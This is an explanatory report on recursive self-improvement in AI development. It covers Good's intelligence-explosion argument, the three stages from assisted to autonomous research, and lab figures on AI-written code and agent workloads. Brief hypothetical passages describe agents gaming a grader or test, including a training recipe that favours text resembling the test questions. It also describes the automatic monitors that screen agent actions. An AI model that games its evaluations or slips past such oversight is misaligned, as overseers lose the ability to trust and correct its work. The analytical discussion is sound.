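# Recursive self-improvement: the three stages of AI-driven AI development, the claimed timelines, and the case for and against rapid take-off

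## What is recursive self-improvement, and which steps would have to be automated?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve the development of later AI systems, which are then better at doing the same. It was a thought experiment for decades, but AI companies are now trying to do it, and the firms that build the most capable models use those models to help make the next ones. In the usual account, AI first assists human researchers, then does most of the work under their direction, and finally builds its successor without needing humans.

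### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could design a better one again, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good didn't try to predict how the later machines would work, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought the first one would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition.

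Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's version of the idea back to 1959 and quotes Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. No one had built it by then, but his argument does not depend on the date.

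It leaves open how much better each machine would be and how long each round would take. If each machine is only slightly better at design than the last, while each further improvement is much harder to find, progress will dwindle. The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is whether growth would die out, stay steady or become explosive when an AI uses its gains in intelligence to raise intelligence further.

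### What the "self" refers to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", meant "self" fairly literally. Yudkowsky's early writings describe a "seed AI", a starting program that improves itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the seed AI's defining feature was growth in its capacity to improve, beyond better performance at its tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a programmer asking an AI to write a better algorithm than the one it uses to store its memories. This is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI can install the result in its own code and use the better memory in all its later work. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the invention of farming or science, which supported more inventors and gave them more knowledge but did not change their brains.

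Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest version of this idea. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Schlak (2026) explains in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that such proofs are extremely hard to construct.

Today's language models fit this picture badly. A model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which training produces and which nobody knows how to improve by going through them line by line. The readable code is in the programs that prepare the data, run the training and connect the finished model to its tools. A substantially better model usually requires a new training run. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what precisely the "self" is. For a present-day company, the best answer is therefore its whole development process: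 staff, code, data, chips, tests and the current models used in the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes RSI as a process that can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, without any one AI rewriting itself.

Yudkowsky's wording allows for this. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson objected that economies are full of growth that feeds further growth, and asked for a precise definition of "recursive". Cheaper transport, for instance, permits more specialised industry, including a more specialised transport industry. Yudkowsky replied that in a recursive process, a new feedback loop connects the final output of a chain of improvements to the design of something near its start. A company whose models help to design its next training run has such a loop.

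People disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that Anthropic has not yet built one. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term far more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He includes cases where people do anything from almost all the work to none of it, whether the gains soon fizzle out or explode. Some disputes about whether RSI has begun are therefore only about definitions, because a company can be right that RSI has not arrived in Anthropic's sense while it is well under way in Ord's.

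### How a company makes a frontier model

Writing software is only part of making a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview about forecasts of human-level AI, lists the idea that AI research is just programming among common mistakes. The work has roughly seven steps, which overlap and repeat. How easily AI can take over a step depends a good deal on what is scarce there (labour, compute, data or judgment) and on whether a program can tell a good result from a bad one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that models can train themselves successfully where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and do worse where they can't.

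Work starts with choosing a research question, which means deciding which weakness of the current model to fix and how. The scarce skill at this step is research judgment, or research taste, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, notice when a line of work is failing, and decide when to stop. A researcher shows it, for example, by abandoning a fashionable method after two disappointing experiments and turning out to be right. No program can grade such a choice when it is made. The answer may take months to arrive, and even then nobody learns what the rejected questions would have yielded. Chen and colleagues point out that deciding what deserves evaluation comes before any evaluation, so better automatic checkers alone would not solve this problem.

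Someone then has to turn the idea into code. The traditional limit is the hours skilled engineers can work. Much of the output is easy to check, because code either passes its tests or fails them. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for AI programming, gives a model a real bug report and the software it concerns, then runs the project's own tests to check whether the repair works. Tests are a weaker measure of whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it, so engineers still review it. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck once AI was producing much more code.

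Small experiments come next, since testing every idea at full size would be too expensive. They use compute, the processing power also needed to train and run models. If a company owns 10,000 chips and commits 7,000 to a large training run, all its experiments and customers must share the other 3,000. Many experiments produce a number that a program can compare with the previous result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

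Much algorithmic progress comes from experiments of this kind. Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that gives the same ability for less compute, or more ability for the same compute, such as a training recipe that matches last year's test scores with half the chip-hours. But an improvement in a small model does not guarantee the same gain in a large one. In one Anthropic project, AI agents did very well on a small-scale AI safety problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

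The company must also prepare data and training tasks. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model learns from a vast body of text and other material. Later it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Good data is scarce in both phases, and the later phase is also short of tasks that can be graded reliably. Salvaggio credits much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an important technique that uses answers a program can mark right or wrong. Research plans can't be marked this way, so someone has to design a grader for them, and a model can learn to exploit a poor grader without becoming any better at planning research. Software can filter data and remove duplicates, but the surest way to find out whether a data set helps is to train a model on it, which again takes compute.

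The next step is the large training run, which combines the chosen methods and data at full scale. Compute is by far the largest cost. The run ties up a great many chips for weeks or months, and a bad decision wastes all that compute. Software can watch for crashes and stalled learning. The length of this step also matters for RSI. Ord notes that some loops of improvement, such as redesigning a model's scaffold (the instructions and tools around it), take seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains soon if nothing else changes.

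Once the model exists, the company has to find out what it can do and whether it is safe. Programs can score tests that have answer keys. One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to figures Anthropic cites from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours two years later, both at a 50% success rate. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it had hardly any longer tasks to test the model on. So good tests are scarce, and they measure only performance on the tasks they include. Ord observes that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on that kind of task but might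 still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

Safety testing depends more on judgment, since no answer key covers situations that nobody has thought to test. Results are also hard to check outside safety. The computer scientist Zitong Yang, whom Schlak interviewed, considers verification the real obstacle to autonomous systems, because an AI that cannot tell whether its new version is any good may stop after the first loop.

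Release is the last step. Managers decide whether the model is good and safe enough, who may use it and under what limits. These decisions require judgment, and no program can settle them, although software can monitor errors and outages afterwards. Serving users also takes compute. Release is the only step that isn't necessary for RSI, because a company can use a new model for its own research before any customer sees it. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' code output, for example, marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release.

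### When a gain feeds the next round

Automating some of these steps would save work, but the saving is recursive only if it lasts and improves the next round of research. Suppose a team using Model A takes 100 days to find improvements worth ten points on a fixed set of tests, and the company uses them to train Model B. The same people, with the same number of chips, then use Model B to look for another ten points, which we assume are no harder to find. If the search takes 80 days, the first round of improvements has sped up the second. If it takes 100 days again, Model B may be a better product, but it hasn't helped the research.

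Holding people and chips fixed matters because a company that doubles its chips may well go faster without a better model. The difficulty of the second search also matters. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence from many industries that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen. If the second ten points would have taken 130 days with Model A but take 100 with Model B, then B has helped, but only enough to keep the pace from dropping.

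When Model A rereads its plan for an experiment and corrects a mistake, that experiment goes better, but Model B, the next generation, gains nothing from it unless someone keeps the correction. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of improvement: local ones like this, changes that a system carries into later use, and changes to the procedures that produce further updates.

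Other gains last but happen only once. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code. If it compiles itself, it might become 50% faster, but doing so again would bring no further gain. This is why *From Grind to Grasp* requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. For the team above, Model C would have to cut the search to less than 80 days.

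A research speed-up is how many times faster research gets done with AI than without it. In the example, if the team would need 200 days without AI and needs 80 with Model B, the speed-up is 2.5. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less. If the work also requires a 60-day training run that nobody can shorten, the full cycle falls from 260 days to 140, a speed-up of about 1.9.

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it, and it counts as fast if it takes months or less. For example, take-off would be fast if an AI equalled a good researcher in January and outclassed every research team in the world by June. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term to mean weeks or hours. If each improvement also makes the next one come sooner, for example if successive improvements take 100, 80 and then 64 days to find, the take-off is an intelligence explosion.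 Progress can be very rapid without an intelligence explosion. In Ord's example, a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into every year without changing the basic shape of the progress curve.

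## What are the three stages of AI-driven AI development?

Research involves choosing a question, doing the work and judging the result. The three-stage account defines each stage by which of these jobs still need people. In stage one, assisted research, people do all three and use AI for parts of the work, such as writing code. In stage two, delegated research, AI systems do most of the work, while people choose the goals and judge the results. In stage three, autonomous research, AI systems choose, run and judge the research and build their successors without needing people.

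One way to tell the stages apart is to imagine that all of a lab's researchers leave for a year. The technicians who keep the data centres running stay, because the stages concern only research. In stage one, research stops immediately. In stage two, the lab's AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) finish their existing work and then have no worthwhile goal, or they keep working but nobody catches their mistakes. In stage three, the agents have built a better model by the time the researchers return.

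Whether AI development needs people is a separate question from whether a company keeps them involved. A company whose AI no longer needs human researchers could still require a person to approve every new model. Another company could leave a weaker AI to work unattended, though the research would probably go badly.

### One experiment at each stage

Suppose a lab tries out its ideas on a small language model, which takes 1,000 chip-hours to train (the equivalent of one chip running for 1,000 hours). If the lab could reach the same test score in fewer chip-hours, it could try more ideas with the chips it has.

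In stage one, a researcher suspects that much of the training text is near-duplicate and teaches the model little. She asks an AI system to write a program that removes the duplicates, reads the code, fixes a mistake and trains the model again. The new run reaches the same score in 800 chip-hours. She repeats the run to check that the result wasn't luck, and the lab adopts the filter. The AI has saved her a day or two of programming, but she had the idea and decided that it worked.

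In stage two, she no longer needs to have the idea. She asks a group of agents for a recipe that reaches the same score in at most 600 chip-hours, and gives them 30,000 chip-hours for experiments. The agents come up with dozens of changes, write the code, test them in short runs and drop the failures. Four days later they deliver a recipe that takes 550 chip-hours. She looks for reasons to distrust it and finds that one change favours text very similar to the test questions. Without that change the recipe takes 620 chip-hours, which misses her target, but she decides that it is good enough.

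The speed test that Anthropic gives each new Claude model is an example of delegated research on a very small scale. People set the goal and the measure of success, and Claude looks for ways to make the code faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. But the task suits AI unusually well, because the results can be judged almost entirely by timing the code and checking that it still works correctly.

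In stage three, an AI system runs the lab's research and chooses its projects without being asked. It finds that a shortage of chips for small experiments is delaying most of the possible projects, so it puts a cheaper training recipe ahead of, say, better mathematics data. Its agents find the recipe, and the system detects the suspicious change, removes it and writes a new test on which the same trick won't work. It uses the saved chip-hours for experiments to develop its successor. Once the successor has been trained and proves to be the better researcher, it takes over the programme.

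### Where the three stages come from

The three-stage wording is a common simplification with no clear single author. Parts of it appear in several older, more detailed accounts.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) distinguishes three levels by how deeply a program changes, regardless of whether people are in charge: plain modification, weak self-improvement, and strong or recursive self-improvement. Only the recursive kind could replace the original algorithm with a completely different approach, and do so repeatedly.

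In June 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman distinguished between two forms of AI-driven development according to whether people are involved. He wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI (Fortune, 2025). He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and contrasted it with an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously. These two forms correspond to stages one and three, but leave out the long stretch between them.

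Anthropic's June 2026 essay fills the gap. It sets out three possible futures:

- **The trend stalls.** AI stays near its present abilities, perhaps because good research judgment can't come from more compute and data, or because chips and energy run short. Today's models still spread through the economy. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does a substantial share of AI development, "but humans continue to set research directions and judge results". Anthropic thinks that this is probably where things are heading.
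- **AI builds its own successors.** People move mostly to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

Anthropic's list describes alternative outcomes rather than successive stages. Two of them, compounding gains and self-built successors, closely resemble stages two and three. But a stall is not the same as stage one, because a company could delegate nearly all its research to AI and then stall.

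Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, which are distinct from the three stages. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software techniques. The main example is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading labs, so stage three would start this loop if the gains were large enough.

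### Other ways to divide the process

Anthropic also has a ladder of tasks, based on how its employees gain responsibility. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic judges that Claude no longer needs people to supply the method in engineering, but is still much worse than people at choosing goals. The ladder doesn't treat judging results as a separate step, so an AI could reach the top and still need someone to check its findings.

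OpenAI describes its goals with job titles. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has spoken of "AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", as quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. The company's further goal is an automated AI researcher. These titles are easy to understand but imprecise, since an intern might fix other people's code or might carry out an assigned project from start to finish.

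The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, instead sets milestones by comparing AI with the best people. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the programming for AI research far faster than a company's best engineer. Next come a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and finally an AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking. These milestones don't match the stages exactly. People could still choose every project a superhuman coder works on, while an AI slightly worse than the best human researcher might be able to run a lab alone.

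In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes its five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also decides what to learn next, and at Level 4, how to adapt after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself, though people may still set objectives, protect the tests, control resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system could belong in stage two if it still relied on people to choose its goals and judge its results.

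The roadmap's levels apply to small experiments as well as to whole companies, so a high level in one experiment is weak evidence of how close a company is to autonomous research. The roadmap places 75.4% of 491 existing papers at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at Level 5. Yet according to The Rundown AI, sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about skills for robots, places its own method at the first three levels even though the underlying model stays frozen and only something outside the model improves.

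Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with a research group devoted to RSI, has a four-phase plan. It wants to build models designed for agents, use them as an "AI Scientist" that does research from start to finish, and then have agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models. In the last phase, "Democratized AI", it hopes countries with modest computing resources will be able to build the AI they need. One of Sakana's existing systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a set of agents that rewrite their own code and keep a family tree of the resulting versions. People designed the whole process, but the agents rewrote the code by themselves and more than doubled their score on SWE-bench, a gain of 30 percentage points.

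The most finely divided scheme has seven milestones, which begin with an AI correcting a single answer and end with RSI. It comes from *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving agents. The survey separately covers which part of a system improves and where the feedback comes from. The feedback may come from people, test results, other AI systems or a feedback method that itself changes with experience.

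| Scheme | Steps | What changes from step to step | Where stage three would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages | Assisted; delegated; autonomous research | How much the research needs people | The last step |
| Anthropic's task ladder | Carry out a task; design the approach; choose the problem | Responsibility | Above the top, since AI must also judge results |
| Anthropic's scenarios | Stall; compounding gains; full RSI | Nothing, as these are alternative futures | Full RSI |
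| OpenAI's goals | Research intern; automated researcher | Seniority | At "researcher", if it needs no supervisor |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman coder; superhuman AI researcher; superintelligent AI researcher; superintelligence | Ability compared with the best people | Probably near superhuman AI researcher |
| Chinese roadmap | Carry out upgrades; diagnose weaknesses; choose what to learn; adapt after release; redesign the process | Control over improvement | Level 5, if people need not set goals or check results |
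| Sakana AI | Models for agents; AI Scientist; RSI; democratised AI | The AI's task, then who benefits | RSI, if AI also chooses the goals |
| Liu and colleagues | Refine answers; train the model; improve its tools and memory; create training environments; automate feedback; improve agent and environment together; RSI | The part that improves and the source of feedback | RSI, if the feedback doesn't depend on people |

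### Where the three stages fit badly

A company is rarely in just one stage, because AI is much better at some steps than at others. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says the same work would normally take two to three days. This is delegated research, or at least delegated engineering, but people at Anthropic still decide which experiments are worth running.

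AI has also begun to judge some results before it is good at choosing questions. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that engineers increasingly use AI to write tests for their code and to check it. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Judging whether code works is easier to hand over to AI than judging whether a research result matters. The three-stage account obscures this difference by treating both as one job called "judging".

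The word "leading" can cause similar confusion. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's explanation that Claude needs only a broad instruction to do most of the job from start to finish, while people supervise. This is stage two because people still give the instruction and supervise the work.

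The unevenness may last. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) argues that a crude form of the loop is already running, and that even a superintelligent AI it produced would probably be "jagged", or far better at some things than at others. One missing ability could keep people in the process for a long time. If the agents in the small-model example could do everything except notice that a recipe had exploited the test, the lab would still need its researcher, perhaps for only an hour a week. It would have automated almost all its working hours without reaching stage three. The share of the work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how soon people will become unnecessary.

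The boundary between stages two and three may also be gradual. In *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, an online discussion, one participant calls RSI a continuum and asks how far out of the loop people must be for it to fully count. Suppose the researcher at first writes every goal herself. Later, the agents suggest ten goals and she picks three. A year after that, they send her a finished plan and she changes one item in a hundred. She still formally chooses the goals, but in practice the agents choose nearly all of them, and it is hard to say when that changed.

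A better question is how much worse the research would go if she approved everything. If it would go just as well, the lab no longer needs her for the research, whatever her official role. If the one item in a hundred she corrects would have wasted a month of computing, the lab still needs her. This is hard to judge in practice because a rare correction may matter a great deal, and a few months without one won't show that.

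### Autonomy and acceleration

Reaching stage three would not by itself make progress accelerate. An autonomous lab might cut the cost of training small models by a fifth in 30 days, then need 40 days for the next fifth and 55 for the one after, so its progress would be slowing even without people involved. A stage-two lab, where people still choose the goals, might make the same cuts in 30 days, then 24, then 19, so its progress would be accelerating. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own work: even if Claude never develops good research judgment, each person can steer far more work than before, which the company takes to imply "compounding acceleration".

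*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a mathematical model that treats the strength of the feedback separately from the amount of human involvement. The outcome depends on how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how long a gain takes to feed back into research. The feedback can be strong even with many people still involved, provided that they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

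How much time removing people saves depends on how long the AI waits for them. If agents search for four days and a researcher checks their recipe in an hour, removing her check shortens the cycle by about 1%. If she takes four days to get to it because she has forty other reports to review, removing her check halves the cycle. But her check might also stop a bad recipe from spoiling the next ten experiments, and these figures don't count that benefit.

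A system can also go on improving by itself without becoming any better at improvement. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is whatever the system changes, such as the model or its tools, Φ is the feedback it gets, and k is the round number. I is the "improver", the mechanism that suggests changes, evaluates them and applies the best. X can improve in every round while I stays the same. In the small-model example, agents might keep finding cheaper recipes with the same search method without ever finding a better way to search. For Liu and colleagues, RSI requires the improver itself to improve.

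*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats an "explosive" transition to superintelligence as possible, particularly if AI systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across a wide range of abilities. This is a claim about what might follow from stage three, and it needs its own evidence.

### Why people still use stages

The stages are still useful for clarifying what people mean by RSI. Transformer quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that RSI "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon". Hubinger includes AI that only assists people, so his statement is consistent with Anthropic's narrower definition. OpenAI also uses the term for AI that helps develop better AI, and refers separately to "full RSI". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve the full version safely.

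The stages also help in designing tests, because each one requires different evidence. To find out whether a lab can delegate a kind of research, testers can give an AI a goal and compare its results with those of a skilled team. To find out whether the AI can work autonomously, they would have to let it choose its own goal and decide when to stop, then have independent experts check its conclusions. They would also need to follow it as it builds a successor, since a good result on one project might not carry over. The Rundown AI adds that anyone who claims RSI should report the amount of research done, the time and money spent on it, and how much people had to help.

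Rules can also be based on these stages. They work best when they apply to a single step of the work, because a company may be in several stages at once. A lab might let its agents adopt any recipe for small experiments, where a mistake wastes a few hundred chip-hours. It could require a named person to approve the recipe for a large training run, and forbid agents from changing the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe. These rules don't require agreement on exactly when stage three begins.

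## How much of the work inside AI labs do AI systems now do?

AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's agents run for about three times as many hours as its researchers work. People still choose most of the research goals. The code and agent-hour figures come from the companies' own records for 2026. They measure different things, and none measures research output directly.

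### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that can edit and run programs by itself. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude. This count probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and ordinary code-generating software wrote some of the remaining lines.

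Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, which a researcher might run once and throw away. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article about the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its public share offering, also gives 90%. If the headline figure includes such code too, it isn't evidence of a rise since May.

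Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google counts code that engineers have checked and approved. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's finance chief told investors that coding agents write about half of the company's code, which engineers review, according to Computer Weekly. But these figures cover all of Google's software, so they are weak evidence about AI research in particular.

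OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that its models were writing or co-writing a share of its code similar to the share at Anthropic, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Co-writing is a looser standard, because it could include a program that a person wrote and a model tidied up.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Unlike a percentage alone, this measure shows whether the company is producing more code. Lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked alone for longer.

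Together, the two figures imply that the amount of Claude-written code merged per engineer is more than six times all the code an engineer used to merge. Most of it must therefore be code that people would not otherwise have written. How much this has helped research depends on what the extra code is for. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

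### What it means for Claude to "lead" a task

Research also includes plenty of work besides coding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a broader index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The statement that Claude leads 26% of the work comes from this paper.

The technology news site IT之家 explains how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its work in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages and documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research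 group that studies trends in AI.

The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. In between, AI may assist, collaborate or lead. Leading is AL4, where people only give a broad instruction and supervise. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a new model struggles with long documents, and Claude designs the comparisons, runs them and writes up the answer, Claude has led the task, even though the researcher chose the question. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes leading as making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, but the definition doesn't require this.

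Of the work Anthropic measured, Claude led less than 1% in February 2026 and about 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% in August, so collaborating without leading was still much more common than leading. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any of the measured work.

Claude's contribution probably grew less than the jump from under 1% to 26% suggests. A task moves up a level only when Claude's part in it crosses a threshold. If Claude needed several corrections on many kinds of task in February and hardly any in August, a moderate gain in reliability could have moved all of them up a level at once. The grading also relies on Claude to assess work by Claude, and a shared blind spot could affect many grades. Even perfect grades wouldn't show how much each task contributes to the next model.

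Anthropic's AI agents do so much work that people can read only a tiny part of it. According to IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to people. These safety checks are separate from any review of the research itself.

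Claude Code users in general divide the work with Claude in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. By this definition, the intern belongs in stage two at most, because people still direct it.

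OpenAI also published records of how its research staff use agents, counting every eight hours of the agents' combined running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The ratio can exceed one because an agent can run all night and a researcher can run several at once. OpenAI found that a growing number of researchers had at least four agents working at the same time, including agents that other agents had started.

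The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running a trained model) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, these rates would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI calculates the daily figures at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs may be quite different. Because use is so uneven, a minority of very heavy users probably accounts for much of the running time, and the typical researcher may have well under three agent-workdays a day. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

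In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with growing use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company also had much more compute, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, output had risen in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction".

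Token counts don't show how much the agents influence planning. A program may take 20,000 tokens, while the instruction "drop the second experiment" takes only a few and could save a month. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

OpenAI's researchers now seem to need less help from colleagues when experiments go wrong. Several teams used to hold office hours for this kind of troubleshooting, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no shift to another channel run by people. These declines are more informative than a count of tokens because they suggest a change in how researchers work.

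AI systems still often need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to study tasks whose outcome it could establish, and grouped them by how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI intern that can complete a task lasting several days may therefore still need someone to correct it along the way.

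Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing corrections, while OpenAI includes successes in which people stepped in.

### Why more activity may not mean more research

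Counting lines of code gives more credit to longer programs. If a model writes 600 lines where a good engineer would write 200, the count triples for a program that does the same job. An engineer who deletes the 400 unnecessary lines may improve the code while merging almost no new lines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in an earlier post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

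Agent hours are also hard to interpret, because an agent's hour can be worth much more or much less than a person's. Claude's two hours on the crashing training jobs at Anthropic replaced days of an engineer's work, but another agent might spend a night repeating a test that could never work. For this reason, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) questions whether 3.1 agent-workdays amount to three extra researchers. Spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. Two researchers might each use $600 of inference, one to test a promising idea and the other to produce charts that nobody reads.

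People also tend to take on more work when AI makes it easier. In a 2025 survey of Anthropic's engineers and researchers, 27% of the work that Claude assisted with was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. According to the company's later report, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have given anyone four years for this, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

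For the same reason, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work that AI does a relatively useless measure, because AI changes which work a company takes on. If people still do 100 important tasks a month, as they did before, and agents now do 900 minor ones as well, AI does 90% of the tasks but the important ones get done no faster.

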